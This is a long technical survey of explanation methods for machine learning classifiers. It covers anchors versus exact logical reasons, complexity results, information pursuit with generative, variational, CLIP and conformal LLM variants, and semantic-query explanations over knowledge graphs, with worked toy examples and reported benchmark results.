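Anchors for tables also use intervals, but the software normally fixes the cuts before the search. An inflated explanation widens the interval until the prediction changes, and so finds the classifier's real cut-off. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview of the field, widening a reason does not raise the computational complexity of finding one. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) calculates the two ends of each interval directly by solving optimisation problems.

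The intervals depend on the order of widening. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 100, and an applicant has an income of 70 and savings of 50. Widening income first gives "income at least 50 and savings at least 50". Widening savings first gives "income at least 70 and savings at least 30". Both rules are correct, and neither can be widened further.

### Testing anchors for counterexamples

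A solver can also test a rule from another method by fixing the features in the rule and looking for an input that the classifier puts in a different class. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for anchors in 2019, starting with the animal classifier. For a pit viper, the anchor was the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset also has none of these, but the classifier labels it an amphibian.

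The classifier does not use hair or teeth, so half of the anchor is irrelevant. The exact reason has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The toad is an effective counterexample because it is a real animal, not an odd combination of features that a solver generated.

Ignatiev and colleagues then explained every distinct record in five datasets. The classifiers were boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, in this case 50 per class. The table gives the share of explanations with at least one counterexample among all possible inputs, and the average number of conditions.

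| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME explanations with a counterexample | Average length of anchor | Average length of exact reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans (lending) | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest (recidivism) | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending scores (compas) | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Credit risk (german) | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

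Anchors did worse than LIME on four of the five datasets, but the comparison favours LIME. LIME requires the user to choose how many features it lists, and Ignatiev and colleagues set that number to the length of an exact reason. Its lists were therefore usually longer than the anchors, and a longer list leaves fewer possible counterexamples.

These percentages also do not show how often each rule fails, because a rule with one counterexample counts the same as a rule with a million. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues estimated the number of exceptions in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*. They used small neural networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, which a program can translate into a logical formula. Another program then estimated how many inputs met each anchor and how many of those the network gave the same class as the original input.

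For 300 random inputs from each dataset, the anchor software reported an average precision above 0.99. Precision estimated by counting over all combinations of feature values differed from the reported precision by an average of 0.34 for income, 0.25 for rearrest and 0.13 for loans. For income, the average precision was therefore roughly 0.65. Narodytska and colleagues expected anchors to do better close to the original input, so they repeated the count on inputs that differed from it in at most half of the features outside the rule. The gaps fell to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08.

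### Whether a counterexample refutes an anchor

The disagreement arises partly because the 2018 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues describes an anchor in two ways. The verbal description is of a rule that fixes the prediction near the instance, whatever the values of the other features. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) takes this description literally and argues that any true anchor should pass the test for a sufficient set of features.

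The mathematical definition is weaker, because it requires only a minimum precision on a stated distribution. Ribeiro and colleagues had already defined precision this way in their 2016 workshop paper. An anchor with one counterexample, or even with exceptions in 5% of cases, can meet this definition.

The distribution can also explain a large gap in precision. Suppose 90% of the toy lender's applicants with a steady income also have low debts, and half have a guarantor regardless of income and debts. The lender then rejects only 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of the applicants with a steady income, so {a} has a precision of 0.95 and qualifies as an anchor. If all combinations count equally, its precision is 0.75. A solver also finds a counterexample to {a}. All three results are correct, but a bank that wants to describe its usual applicants would care most about the precision of 0.95.

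However, the distribution does not account for all the failures. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports a test in which the anchor software sampled evenly from all combinations, the same distribution used to judge the rules. The anchors still were not both highly precise and short. They also often included features that were not on the path the instance took through the tree, much like the hair and teeth in the pit viper's anchor. The 2019 counts are therefore best read as a warning against using an anchor outside its own distribution, but the decision-tree results also point to a fault in the search or its sampling.

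### Allowing exceptions without sampling

Exact reasons have their own practical problem, which is length. *Logic-Based Explainability* acknowledges that in some domains they contain far more features than a person can take in. One remedy is to allow some exceptions but calculate their share from the classifier itself. A set S then qualifies if

P( f(z) = f(x) | z has the values x_S ) ≥ τ,

where z comes from a stated distribution, usually one in which all combinations are equally likely. This is the precision condition for anchors, and at τ = 1 it gives back the first condition for an exact reason. For the toy applicant, {a} qualifies at τ = 0.75.

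For a single decision tree, a fast algorithm can find a minimal exact reason by dropping features one at a time, but *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that finding a minimal set of features can be hard once exceptions are allowed.

Adding a feature to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, but it can lower the precision of a set that allows exceptions, as adding "c = 0" to {a} does in the toy classifier. A set can therefore fail the test while a smaller set inside it passes, so a search that stops when it can't remove any single feature may miss the smaller set. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) avoids this problem by using a weaker definition of minimality, which allows a fast algorithm for decision trees.

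### Why small reasons are hard to find

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) study how hard it is to decide whether a classifier with d yes-or-no features has a set of at most k features with precision at least τ. They prove that for τ from 0.5 up to but not including 1, this problem is complete for the class NP^PP, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. No known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in general.

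The problem is difficult because the number of candidate sets grows exponentially with d, and calculating the precision of even one set can require counting exponentially many inputs. Sampling largely removes the counting problem, because a few thousand model calls give a good estimate unless the true precision is very close to τ.

Even finding a set close to the smallest size is hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest one, for any α above zero. With d = 784 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 400. Returning all d features already guarantees a set at most d times the smallest size, and a fast algorithm can guarantee little better than that.

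The result covers neural networks because a network can reproduce any logical circuit. It also applies to anchors when every feature is true half the time and independent of the others. Each extra condition then halves the coverage, so the anchor with the greatest coverage is also the shortest. The anchor search is not guaranteed to find it, and the theorem shows that no fast search could be guaranteed to find it for every classifier. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) extends the result to decision trees, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. These are worst-case results, and a particular classifier may be much easier to explain.

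Blanc, Lange and Tan avoid the barrier in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) by accepting a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm uses only model calls to follow the path the instance would take through a decision tree that approximates the classifier, without building the rest of the tree. The guarantee applies to most randomly drawn inputs instead of every input, and it allows a small share of exceptions. The limit on the explanation's size depends on how many features an exact reason may need for the input that requires the most, not on the size of the smallest explanation for the instance being explained.

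This limit on the explanation's size grows as a power of the number of features an exact reason needs, and it also grows as the permitted errors shrink. For an image with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, the square of that number exceeds 784 once an exact reason needs more than 28 pixels. A limit above 784 is useless, because the list of all pixels is always a sufficient explanation. The algorithm is therefore most useful for classifiers that have many features but need only a handful for any one prediction, which is rarely true of networks that take raw pixels as input.

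### Neural networks within reach

Exact methods for neural networks rely on verifiers, programs that can prove that no input in a given region changes the class. Recent work often shrinks the region to make the proof easier. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) lets the features outside the explanation vary only within a small distance of their original values. A set of pixels can then count as sufficient even if replacing the rest of the picture would change the class. This guarantee is much weaker than the one in the original definition, so part of the progress since 2018 comes from solving an easier problem.

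*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas the 2018 experiments used networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. It uses a new definition of a verified explanation, meant to be more realistic for large networks. Explaining one image still takes about an hour for networks with tens of millions of parameters, even though these networks were trained specifically to be easy to verify.

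*FAME* (2026) saves time by calculating an outer limit on the network's possible outputs instead of their exact range. If the class cannot change even within that limit, the method can safely drop the features concerned. When the limit is too wide, the explanation keeps features it does not need. The paper tests how the method scales on a residual network (one with shortcuts between layers) that classifies small colour photographs.

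Another option is to choose a classifier that is easier to explain. A neural additive model runs a separate small network on each feature and adds up the results, so a verifier can examine the small networks one at a time. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this to reduce the number of verifier calls to one that grows only logarithmically with the number of features. But an additive model cannot represent every rule, such as one that approves only applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) lets each small network take several features as input, which makes the models substantially more accurate. Finding the smallest exact reason then becomes hard again, even if each network takes only a few features. Verifiers also still cannot handle state-of-the-art networks.

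## Classifying by asking questions about the input

Anchors and exact reasons both explain a classifier after it has been built. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object to this approach because there is little guarantee that such an explanation reflects how the classifier works. They cite a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that several popular methods for highlighting important pixels behaved like edge detectors and were insensitive to the parameters of the network they were meant to explain. The objection applies less to exact reasons, which come with a proof.

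An alternative is a classifier that asks questions from a fixed set, such as 312 questions about a bird's appearance, until it is confident enough to predict the class. The prediction depends only on the answers, so the list of questions and answers is a complete account of the evidence. The drawback is that this method can only replace an existing classifier, not explain it.

### Sufficient query sets and strategies

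A classifier of this kind can be no better than its questions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call a query set Q sufficient for the class Y if, for every input x and class y,

P( y | x ) = P( y | the answers q(x) to all queries q in Q ).

Two inputs with the same answers to every query must therefore have the same class probabilities. The toy lender approves an applicant when (a and b) or c holds, so the set {a, b} is not sufficient. Two applicants with a steady income and high debts have the same answers to both queries, but if only one has a guarantor, the lender approves only that one. Adding c makes the set sufficient. Sufficiency here is a property of the whole query set across all inputs, whereas an exact reason is sufficient for a single prediction.

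A strategy is a rule that takes the questions and answers so far and returns either the next query or the instruction to stop. The first query has no answers to depend on, so it is the same for every input. The explanation of a prediction is the list of query-answer pairs collected before the stop. Chattopadhyay and colleagues look for the strategy that minimises

the average number of queries, subject to: average distance between P( Y | X ) and P( Y | explanation ) ≤ ε.

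If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the condition means that reading the explanation leaves, on average, at most ε bits more uncertainty about the class than seeing the whole input does.

Choosing the queries in sequence also makes the explanations unambiguous. The decision to stop depends only on the answers so far, so after a given sequence of answers the strategy either always stops or always continues. If the lender's system could instead use the whole application to decide where to stop, it might explain one approval by "no guarantor, steady income" and one rejection by "no guarantor, steady income, high debts". A reader who sees the first explanation could not tell whether those two answers are enough for approval, because the explanation of the rejection begins with the same two answers.

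Every strategy amounts to a decision tree with a query at each branching point. Finding the tree that needs the fewest queries on average was shown to be NP-complete in 1976, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

### The greedy rule

Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore settle for information pursuit, which only approximates the best strategy. Donald Geman, one of the five authors of the 2022 paper, introduced it with Bruno Jedynak in 1996 as "active testing", in work on tracking roads in satellite images. Their program observed one part of the picture at a time and used mutual information to decide where to look next. The rule is:

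first query = the q with the largest I( q(X); Y )

each later query = the q with the largest I( q(X); Y | answers so far )

Here I is the mutual information from the goldfinch example. After the first step, the calculation covers only inputs that match the answers so far.

When the input determines the class, as a photograph of one object usually does, the method stops querying once the most probable class has a probability of at least 1 − ε. Otherwise, it stops when no remaining query would give more than ε bits of information.

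The second rule needs a safeguard. For example, a lender might approve only applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions, each true half the time. Each query alone has zero mutual information with the decision, so the method would stop at once. But after either query is answered, the other provides a full bit of information about the decision. The method therefore continues for a set number of further queries and stops only if they all remain uninformative.

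If the query set contained every possible yes-or-no question about the class, and the input determined the class, information pursuit would provably need between H(Y) and H(Y) + 1 queries on average, at most one more than the best strategy. For 200 equally common bird species, that is between 7.6 and 8.6 questions. Real query sets are far smaller. A user can ask about the bird's belly, but not whether the bird belongs to an arbitrary list of 100 species. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe finding a guarantee for such query sets as an open problem. In their bird experiment, the average was 14.7 questions.

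### The toy lender, question by question

The lender approves five of the eight equally likely applicants, so the initial entropy is 0.954 bits. Half of the applicants have a guarantor (c), and all of them are approved, which leaves no entropy. For the other half, the chance of approval is one in four and the entropy is 0.811 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.406 bits, so asking about c reduces the entropy by 0.55 bits. The same calculation gives a reduction of only 0.05 bits for each of a and b, so the method asks about c first.

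For the applicant with a steady income, low debts and no guarantor, it continues as follows.

| Step | Query | Expected information | Answer | Chance of approval after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 62.5% |
| 1 | c: guarantor? | 0.55 bits | no | 25% |
| 2 | a: steady income? | 0.31 bits | yes | 50% |
| 3 | b: low debts? | 1 bit | yes | 100% |

At step 2, a and b are equally informative, so the method chooses between them arbitrarily. The answer to a increases the uncertainty from 0.811 bits to 1 bit. This can happen because mutual information is an average over possible answers, and a "no" would have made rejection certain.

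The explanation has three answers, while the anchor for the same applicant has two conditions, "a = 1 and b = 1". The anchor search uses the whole application to choose its conditions, so it can leave out the guarantor. Information pursuit selects its first question without any information about the applicant, so it starts with the one that helps most on average, c. This strategy needs an average of 1.75 questions per applicant, compared with 2.25 for the best strategy that begins with a or b, but for some applicants, including the one in the example, the question about c is unnecessary.

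The explanation keeps the answer "no guarantor", which counted against the applicant, even though the lender would have approved the application with or without a guarantor. The exact search could remove this answer afterwards. The shortened explanation would still be a valid reason for the prediction, but it would no longer show how the classifier reached it.

### Estimating the probabilities with a generative model

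Anyone can calculate the mutual information by hand when there are only eight possible inputs, but for photographs the method has to learn the probabilities of the answers from data. Counting training examples fails after a few questions because no example matches all the answers so far. The same problem limits the depth of ordinary decision trees.

Earlier versions of information pursuit assumed that the answers are independent of each other once the class is known. This is often false. Among goldfinches, for instance, a yellow belly and a yellow back tend to go together, because both depend on the season. Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduce hidden variables z to account for such links and assume independence only when both the class and z are fixed:

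P( answers, z, y ) = P(y) × P(z) × ∏ P( q(x) | z, y ),

where the product runs over all queries. A variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns hidden variables from data, supplies the terms in the product. The method then chooses each query in four steps.

1. For each class, it draws many values of z that fit the answers so far.
2. For each value, the network predicts the answer to every query, and the method averages the predictions.
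3. It calculates the mutual information between each query and the class and asks the best one.
4. It updates the class probabilities with Bayes' rule.

The first step uses the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which moves z through many small steps:

new z = z + η ∇U(z) + √(2η) × random noise.

U(z) is the logarithm of the joint probability of z and the answers so far, for the class in question, and η is the step size. The gradient term ∇U pushes z towards values that make those answers likely, and the noise stops it from settling on a single value. After enough steps, the values of z are approximately a sample from its distribution given the class and the answers so far. The image experiments used 12,000 samples for each question.

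The method computes only the branch of the decision tree that the current input follows, rather than building the whole tree, so the branch can be very deep. The quality of the questions depends on how well the generative model matches the real data.

### Accuracy and number of questions

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the method on three sets of small images, with three-by-three-pixel patches as queries; on bird photographs with 312 attributes; and on short news texts, where the method could check for the presence of any of 1,000 words. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same generative model given all the answers, the best neural network on the unrestricted input, and a decision tree built from the same queries. For the three sets of small images, the number of queries is the average needed to reach 99% confidence.

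| Task | Queries in the set | Average asked | Information pursuit | All answers | Unrestricted network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 676 | 5.2 | 96.8% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 90.2% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 676 | 12.9 | 91.0% | 94.3% | 98.8% | 78.0% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 676 | 14.5 | 85.6% | 87.6% | 96.7% | 80.8% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 312 | 14.7 | 76.7% | 76.8% | 82.7% | 68.8% |
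| News topics (HuffPost) | 1,000 | 199.3 | 71.2% | 71.7% | 86.5% | 63.0% |

Stopping early lowers accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The larger loss is between the "all answers" and "unrestricted network" columns, and it comes mostly from the queries, since an ordinary neural network trained on all the answers did at most 0.9 points better than the generative model, and slightly worse on birds and news. For clothing, the method first converts each grey-scale image to black and white, which makes shirts and pullovers hard to tell apart. The news queries ignore word order, and the gap there is 15 points. The theory assumes a sufficient query set, but none of these five sets fully meets that condition.

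The short explanations are easy to follow. For a handwritten 6, the first patch was near the centre of the image, and its content made 1 the most likely digit. A second patch just below it contained a horizontal stroke, which left 2, 3, 6 and 8. After two more patches, the model was over 90% confident that the digit was a 6. For a photograph of a great crested flycatcher, five answers about body shape, beak and yellow plumage reduced 200 species to four. An answer about the breast then ruled out two species with black breasts, and one about the back ruled out the tropical kingbird. After nine questions, the model was 99% confident.

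The news explanations differ because the average text contains only 8.6 of the 1,000 words, so nearly every answer is "no", which gives very little information. One travel article took 125 questions. The word "eat" first pointed to food or wellness, and then "visit", "york" and "bar" shifted the prediction to travel. Chattopadhyay and colleagues displayed only the 20 questions that changed the class probabilities most. This shorter list is far easier to read, but it is not a complete explanation because the prediction also depended on the other 105 answers. An anchor can name the informative words directly because its search starts from the text.

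Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared the patches chosen by information pursuit with those chosen by two attribution methods, which score each pixel of an image by its importance to a network's prediction. For each image, they took as many top-scoring patches as information pursuit had used and measured how often a generative model could identify the correct class from those patches alone.

| Method that chose the patches | Digits | Japanese characters | Clothing |
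|---|---|---|---|
| Information pursuit | 96.8% | 91.0% | 85.6% |
| DeepSHAP | 88.0% | 88.9% | 88.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 78.5% | 84.9% | 78.5% |

Information pursuit came first on two of the three datasets. The test favours it because it chooses patches to make the class predictable for this kind of generative model, whereas the attribution methods explain a different network. The test also measures agreement with the true class, so a faithful explanation of that network's mistakes would score badly. This makes DeepSHAP's win on clothing more surprising, although DeepSHAP has the advantage of seeing the whole image before choosing.

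### Training a network to choose the questions

Langevin sampling is slow. In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) report that using it to choose one patch of a handwritten digit took about 47 seconds, and that a run over the full set of test digits took weeks. Their new version takes 0.11 seconds per patch on the same hardware.

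The method needs no generative model. One neural network, the querier, takes the answers so far and picks the next query. A second, the classifier, takes those answers plus the new one and returns class probabilities. In each training step, the program reveals a random selection of answers for a labelled example, the querier picks one more query, and the program adjusts both networks to raise the probability the classifier gives the correct class.

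This exercise teaches the querier to follow the greedy rule. Let s be the answers so far. The average loss that training minimises is equal to

I( X; Y | s ) − I( q(X); Y | s ) + (the classifier's error),

where the last term is the divergence between the true class probabilities and the ones the classifier returns. The first term is the information about the class that the input still holds, and no choice of query affects it. The loss is therefore smallest when the querier picks the query with the most mutual information and the classifier returns the true probabilities. For the toy lender before any question, the first term is 0.954 bits. Asking c reduces the loss to 0.406 bits, while asking a leaves it at 0.906.

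The proof assumes perfect training on every possible history of answers, but hundreds of queries produce far too many histories to train on. Training therefore starts with randomly selected queries and then moves to queries that the querier itself would select. Real networks can select questions in a slightly different order from the exact rule.

For a given number of questions, the new version was more accurate than the generative one on Japanese characters and clothing, and slightly less accurate on digits, birds and news. It also handles colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, it classified 93.6% correctly using 9.8 of 49 patches on average, compared with 95.5% for a network given the whole picture. The patches are large, though, so ten of them can cover about 60% of the image. The news task still took 196 questions.

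Medical diagnosis is a natural application because doctors also choose each question based on earlier answers. The queries are about symptoms, and each method could use up to 20. BSODA is a version of information pursuit that uses a generative model. REFUEL learns which questions to use through reinforcement learning, in which a program is rewarded for correct diagnoses.

| Dataset | BSODA | REFUEL | Variational version |
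|---|---|---|---|
| SymCAT, 200 diseases | 55.6% | 54.8% | 68.1% |
| SymCAT, 300 diseases | 47.5% | 48.2% | 59.9% |
| SymCAT, 400 diseases | 44.6% | 43.8% | 51.3% |
| MuZhi, 4 diseases | 72.6% | 71.8% | 70.6% |
| Dxy, 5 diseases | 81.1% | 75.7% | 80.6% |

The large gains are on SymCAT, whose patients are synthetic. On MuZhi and Dxy, which contain real cases from Chinese health websites, the new version did slightly worse than BSODA. Each of these two datasets has only about 500 training examples, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues had expected generative models to do better on small datasets. These results give little reason to expect the same gains with real patients. A reader can still follow how a diagnosis developed. In one SymCAT case, the patient reported itching skin, and the eleventh query revealed painful urination. This left two likely diseases, and further questions brought the probability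 of genital herpes to 80%.

### Language models that propose and answer the questions

Someone has to supply the answers for training, and the bird collection, with 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes, needs about 3.7 million of them. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) identifies this labelling by experts as the reason the method had been limited to small tasks, and uses large pretrained models instead.

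*Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Vision Models* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal, 2024) applies the idea to image classification. In the main step, according to slides from the Vidal Lab, existing vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, provide provisional answers for the training images. A question-answering system then learns from these answers without human annotation.

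*Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) uses one such model, CLIP, to answer the queries directly. Language models write many candidate queries, and training selects a useful set. CLIP turns a phrase and a picture into two lists of numbers and scores how well they match. The program rescales the scores for each picture so that the worst-matching query in the set gets 0 and the best gets 1, and it counts anything above 0.5 as a "yes".

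Kolek and colleagues keep only the "yes" or "no" because the score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present, which a classifier could use without the reader's knowledge. They report that this rounding lowers accuracy. Because of the rescaling, every picture gets at least one "yes" and one "no", whatever it shows, and adding or removing one query can change the answer to another. "Yes" therefore means that a phrase fits the picture well compared with the other phrases in the set.

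With a budget of 10 questions, this version classified 95.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With 100 questions, it reached 74.5% on the bird photographs. The 2023 version, which used a network trained on human annotations to answer the questions, reached 75.2% with an average of 19. Many pictures may not need the full budget, but the difference suggests that CLIP's answers about fine details of plumage are less informative than the trained network's.

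In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025), the input is a conversation in which one language model asks questions and another answers them, either in the game of 20 Questions or as doctor and patient. Choosing the questions is difficult because language models are often far too confident or not confident enough. When Chan and colleagues estimated the remaining uncertainty from the model's own probabilities, the estimate stayed almost flat throughout a game of 20 Questions, so it gave no useful guidance about what to ask next.

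This method measures uncertainty by the size of a prediction set instead of entropy. A prediction set is a list of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The method uses practice conversations with known labels to find a threshold that the correct label's score exceeded in at least 90% of them. For a new conversation, the set contains every label that scores above that threshold. If an overconfident model often gives the correct label a very low score, the threshold is lower and the sets are larger, so set size can reflect uncertainty that the model's own probabilities don't show.

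The link to information pursuit is an inequality. If the set C(X) misses the correct label with probability α, then with plenty of practice data, approximately,

H( Y | X ) ≤ λ + (1 − α) log₂( average size of C(X) ),

where λ depends only on α and the number of possible labels. The method picks the question expected to leave the smallest sets, which minimises this upper limit on the entropy. The limit can be loose. With 20 labels and α = 0.1, λ is about 1.04 bits, so even sets with a single label would not prove that the uncertainty is below one bit. The question that minimises the limit also need not be the one that minimises the entropy itself.

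The 90% figure is an average over many possible conversations of the same length. A guarantee for one specific sequence of questions would need enough practice conversations with that same history, and 100 possible questions give a million sequences of just three. A patient therefore can't treat the figure as the reliability of their own consultation.

Chan and colleagues report that their method predicts better and needs shorter conversations in 20 Questions than earlier versions of information pursuit. On MediQ, a set of medical cases, its accuracy was competitive with that of a model that predicts in a single turn. This is a reasonable result for a method meant mainly to show its steps, but it is not evidence that asking questions improves the diagnosis.

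### Wrong answers

At prediction time, the user rarely has the true answers, so a network predicts them, sometimes incorrectly. In the 2022 bird experiment, Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained the generative model on the network's answers instead of the human annotations. The model could then learn how much evidence each answer provides.

Among the eight photographs of goldfinches and crows, a correct "yes" to the question about a yellow belly proves that the bird is a goldfinch. Suppose the network outputs "yes" for 90% of birds with a yellow belly and 10% of the others. Among the eight, it would output "yes" for 1.8 bright goldfinches, 0.2 dull ones and 0.4 crows on average. A "yes" then makes a goldfinch 83% likely instead of certain, and a model trained on these answers would learn the 83% figure.

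This protects the prediction, but the false answer still appears in the explanation. Kolek and colleagues show the questions that led their classifier to label a photograph a jellyfish. CLIP answered "yes" to "spaghetti-like strands", a fair description of tentacles, and to "swims". It also wrongly answered "yes" to "anemone", which left jellyfish and sea anemone as the two main candidates. A "yes" to "UFO", presumably because of the bell-shaped body, then made the classifier favour jellyfish. The explanation correctly records what the classifier relied on, but part of it misdescribes the picture. Kolek and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable answers harm both the accuracy and the explanations, and they call for better answering systems.

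Prediction sets handle errors similarly. If the practice conversations contain the same kinds of wrong answers, the sets grow to maintain the 90%, but they don't show which answer was wrong.

### Whether the black box has only moved

Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that each query has a clear meaning for the user, even though a deep network still decides whether the belly is yellow and nobody can inspect how. They contrast this with neural decision trees, in which a network also learns the questions. In their example of such a tree for birds, it was impossible to tell what the first question was about, even from pictures on either side of the split. When the question is about a named attribute, a reader can check the answer against the photograph, as with the anemone.

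The reply establishes what an answer means, but not how the network produced it. If the network outputs "yellow belly" because of a yellow flower in the background, and the bird happens to have a yellow belly, the explanation looks correct and doesn't show that the classifier will fail on other pictures. Detecting this would require explaining the answering network itself, with an anchor or an exact reason.

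The labels in the bird experiment are another weakness. The human annotations were so noisy that Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most photographs of a species were annotated as having black wings, all of them were labelled that way. A goldfinch in dull winter plumage could therefore be labelled as having a yellow belly. A network trained on such labels can do well by recognising the species first and then returning its typical attributes, which would mean it had classified the bird before the first question was asked. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the accuracy figures don't rule it out. Checking the answers against photographs of untypical birds would be a better test.

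The 2023 version adds two more opaque parts, the querier and the network that turns answers into class probabilities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had themselves criticised concept bottleneck networks, which predict named concepts and then the class, because the second step is still a black box. Their own method has the advantage of showing how the probabilities change after each answer, but it doesn't explain why they change.

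A person can also answer the questions. In 2014, Branson and colleagues used information pursuit to identify birds from users' answers about each bird's pose and attributes. This removes the need for an answering network, but someone must spend time on every prediction, and errors remain, since human annotators had labelled the bird photographs unreliably.

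## Explanations written as database and knowledge-graph queries

Semantic queries use named properties, as information pursuit does, but they can explain an existing classifier, whereas information pursuit needs one built around its questions. *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* gives the example of a program that predicts from a recording of a patient's cough whether the patient should seek medical advice. An explanation in terms of the program's input would point to parts of the sound wave, which mean little to a doctor. Liartis and colleagues argue that an explanation should use terms doctors already know, such as "sore throat" and "dry cough". It should also be a formal query, so that a computer can work out exactly which patients it describes.

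The terms and the relations between them come from a knowledge graph. In the cough example, this could be SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary, which records that a dry cough is a cough and that a cough is a lung finding. Users can swap vocabularies, so a doctor and a software developer can examine the same classifier in different terms. *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017) had used description logic, a formal language for defining such terms, to explain neural networks.

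### How the search finds a query

The method needs a collection of items, each with a raw form, such as a photograph, and a description in the knowledge graph. The classifier takes only the raw form as input.

1. The classifier assigns a class to the raw form of every item.
2. The method collects the items that received the class of interest.
3. A search looks for a query that returns those items and no others, using only the descriptions.

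The third step, called query reverse engineering, searches for a query that produces a given set of answers. This reverses the usual process, in which a user writes a query and the database returns the answers.

Suppose a classifier labels four photographs "pet" or "other".

| Image | Description | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, sofa | pet |
| 2 | dog, chair | pet |
| 3 | dog, tree | other |
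| 4 | chair, window | other |

The graph also records that cats and dogs are animals and that sofas and chairs are furniture. Let A be the set of images a query returns and P the set the classifier labels "pet". Liartis and colleagues measure the match in three ways:

precision = |A ∩ P| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ P| / |P|

degree = |A ∩ P| / |A ∪ P|

Precision is the share of returned images that are in the class, and recall is the share of images in the class that the query returns. The degree is 1 only if the query returns exactly the images in the class.

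| Query: the image contains | Images returned | Precision | Recall | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an animal and furniture | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a cat | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| an animal | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| a dog | 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Liartis and colleagues call a rule correct if its precision is 1, even if it misses most of the class. For example, "a cat" is correct even though it misses image 2. For rules with lower precision, they list the exceptions, such as image 3 for "an animal".

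The number of possible queries can be infinite, so the search builds them from the items. It begins with one query for each item in the class, containing everything the graph records about that item. It then merges the two most similar queries into one that describes both, and repeats this until one query is left. For images 1 and 2, the cat and the dog are both animals, and the sofa and the chair are both furniture, so the merged query requires an animal and furniture. Early queries tend to have high precision and low recall, and later ones the reverse, so the user sees the best query on each measure.

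The most thorough way of merging descriptions always finds a query that matches the class exactly, if one exists. It pairs every object in one description with every object in the other, so the query can quickly become unmanageably large. Merging ten images with five objects each could produce a query with 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, objects before the program removes the redundant ones. One faster version discards queries above a size limit, and another matches each object with at most one counterpart, but neither is guaranteed to find an exact query when one exists.

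### Results on shapes, deserts, mushrooms and digits

The clearest success is on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated pictures of cubes, cylinders and spheres with a deliberate bias. The first class consists of pictures with a large cube and a large cylinder, but in the training pictures the large cube is always grey. A network reached 99.4% accuracy on validation pictures with the same bias, but on test pictures without it, recognised only 118 of the 750 in the first class.

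Liartis and colleagues used all 2,250 test pictures as the described collection. The network assigned 125 of them to the first class. The best correct rule required a large grey cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object, and it returned 83 of the 125. When they removed the metal object by hand, the query returned 93 of the 125 and still no pictures from outside the class, so the search had included an unnecessary condition. The colour was essential, because without "grey" the original query returned 108 pictures from the class and 547 others.

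In another experiment, the classifier sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It confused "desert road" and "desert sand" more than any other pair, so Liartis and colleagues collected 273 photographs that it had assigned to one of the two. They took the descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, and the hierarchy of terms from WordNet, a dictionary that links specific words to more general ones.

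| Class | Query: the photograph contains | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road | an animal | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Desert road | a field, a natural object, a giraffe, a body part and a woody plant | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Desert sand | an "instrumentality" (equipment, vehicles and the like) and a road | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Desert sand | a physical entity | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Oddly, animals indicate a desert road and roads indicate desert sand. Heatmaps of the areas that influenced the classifier supported both associations in several photographs, and Liartis and colleagues suspect wrong labels in the training data. The last query in the table is useless because it returns all 273 photographs. Its precision is therefore the share of them labelled "desert sand", much like the precision of an empty anchor.

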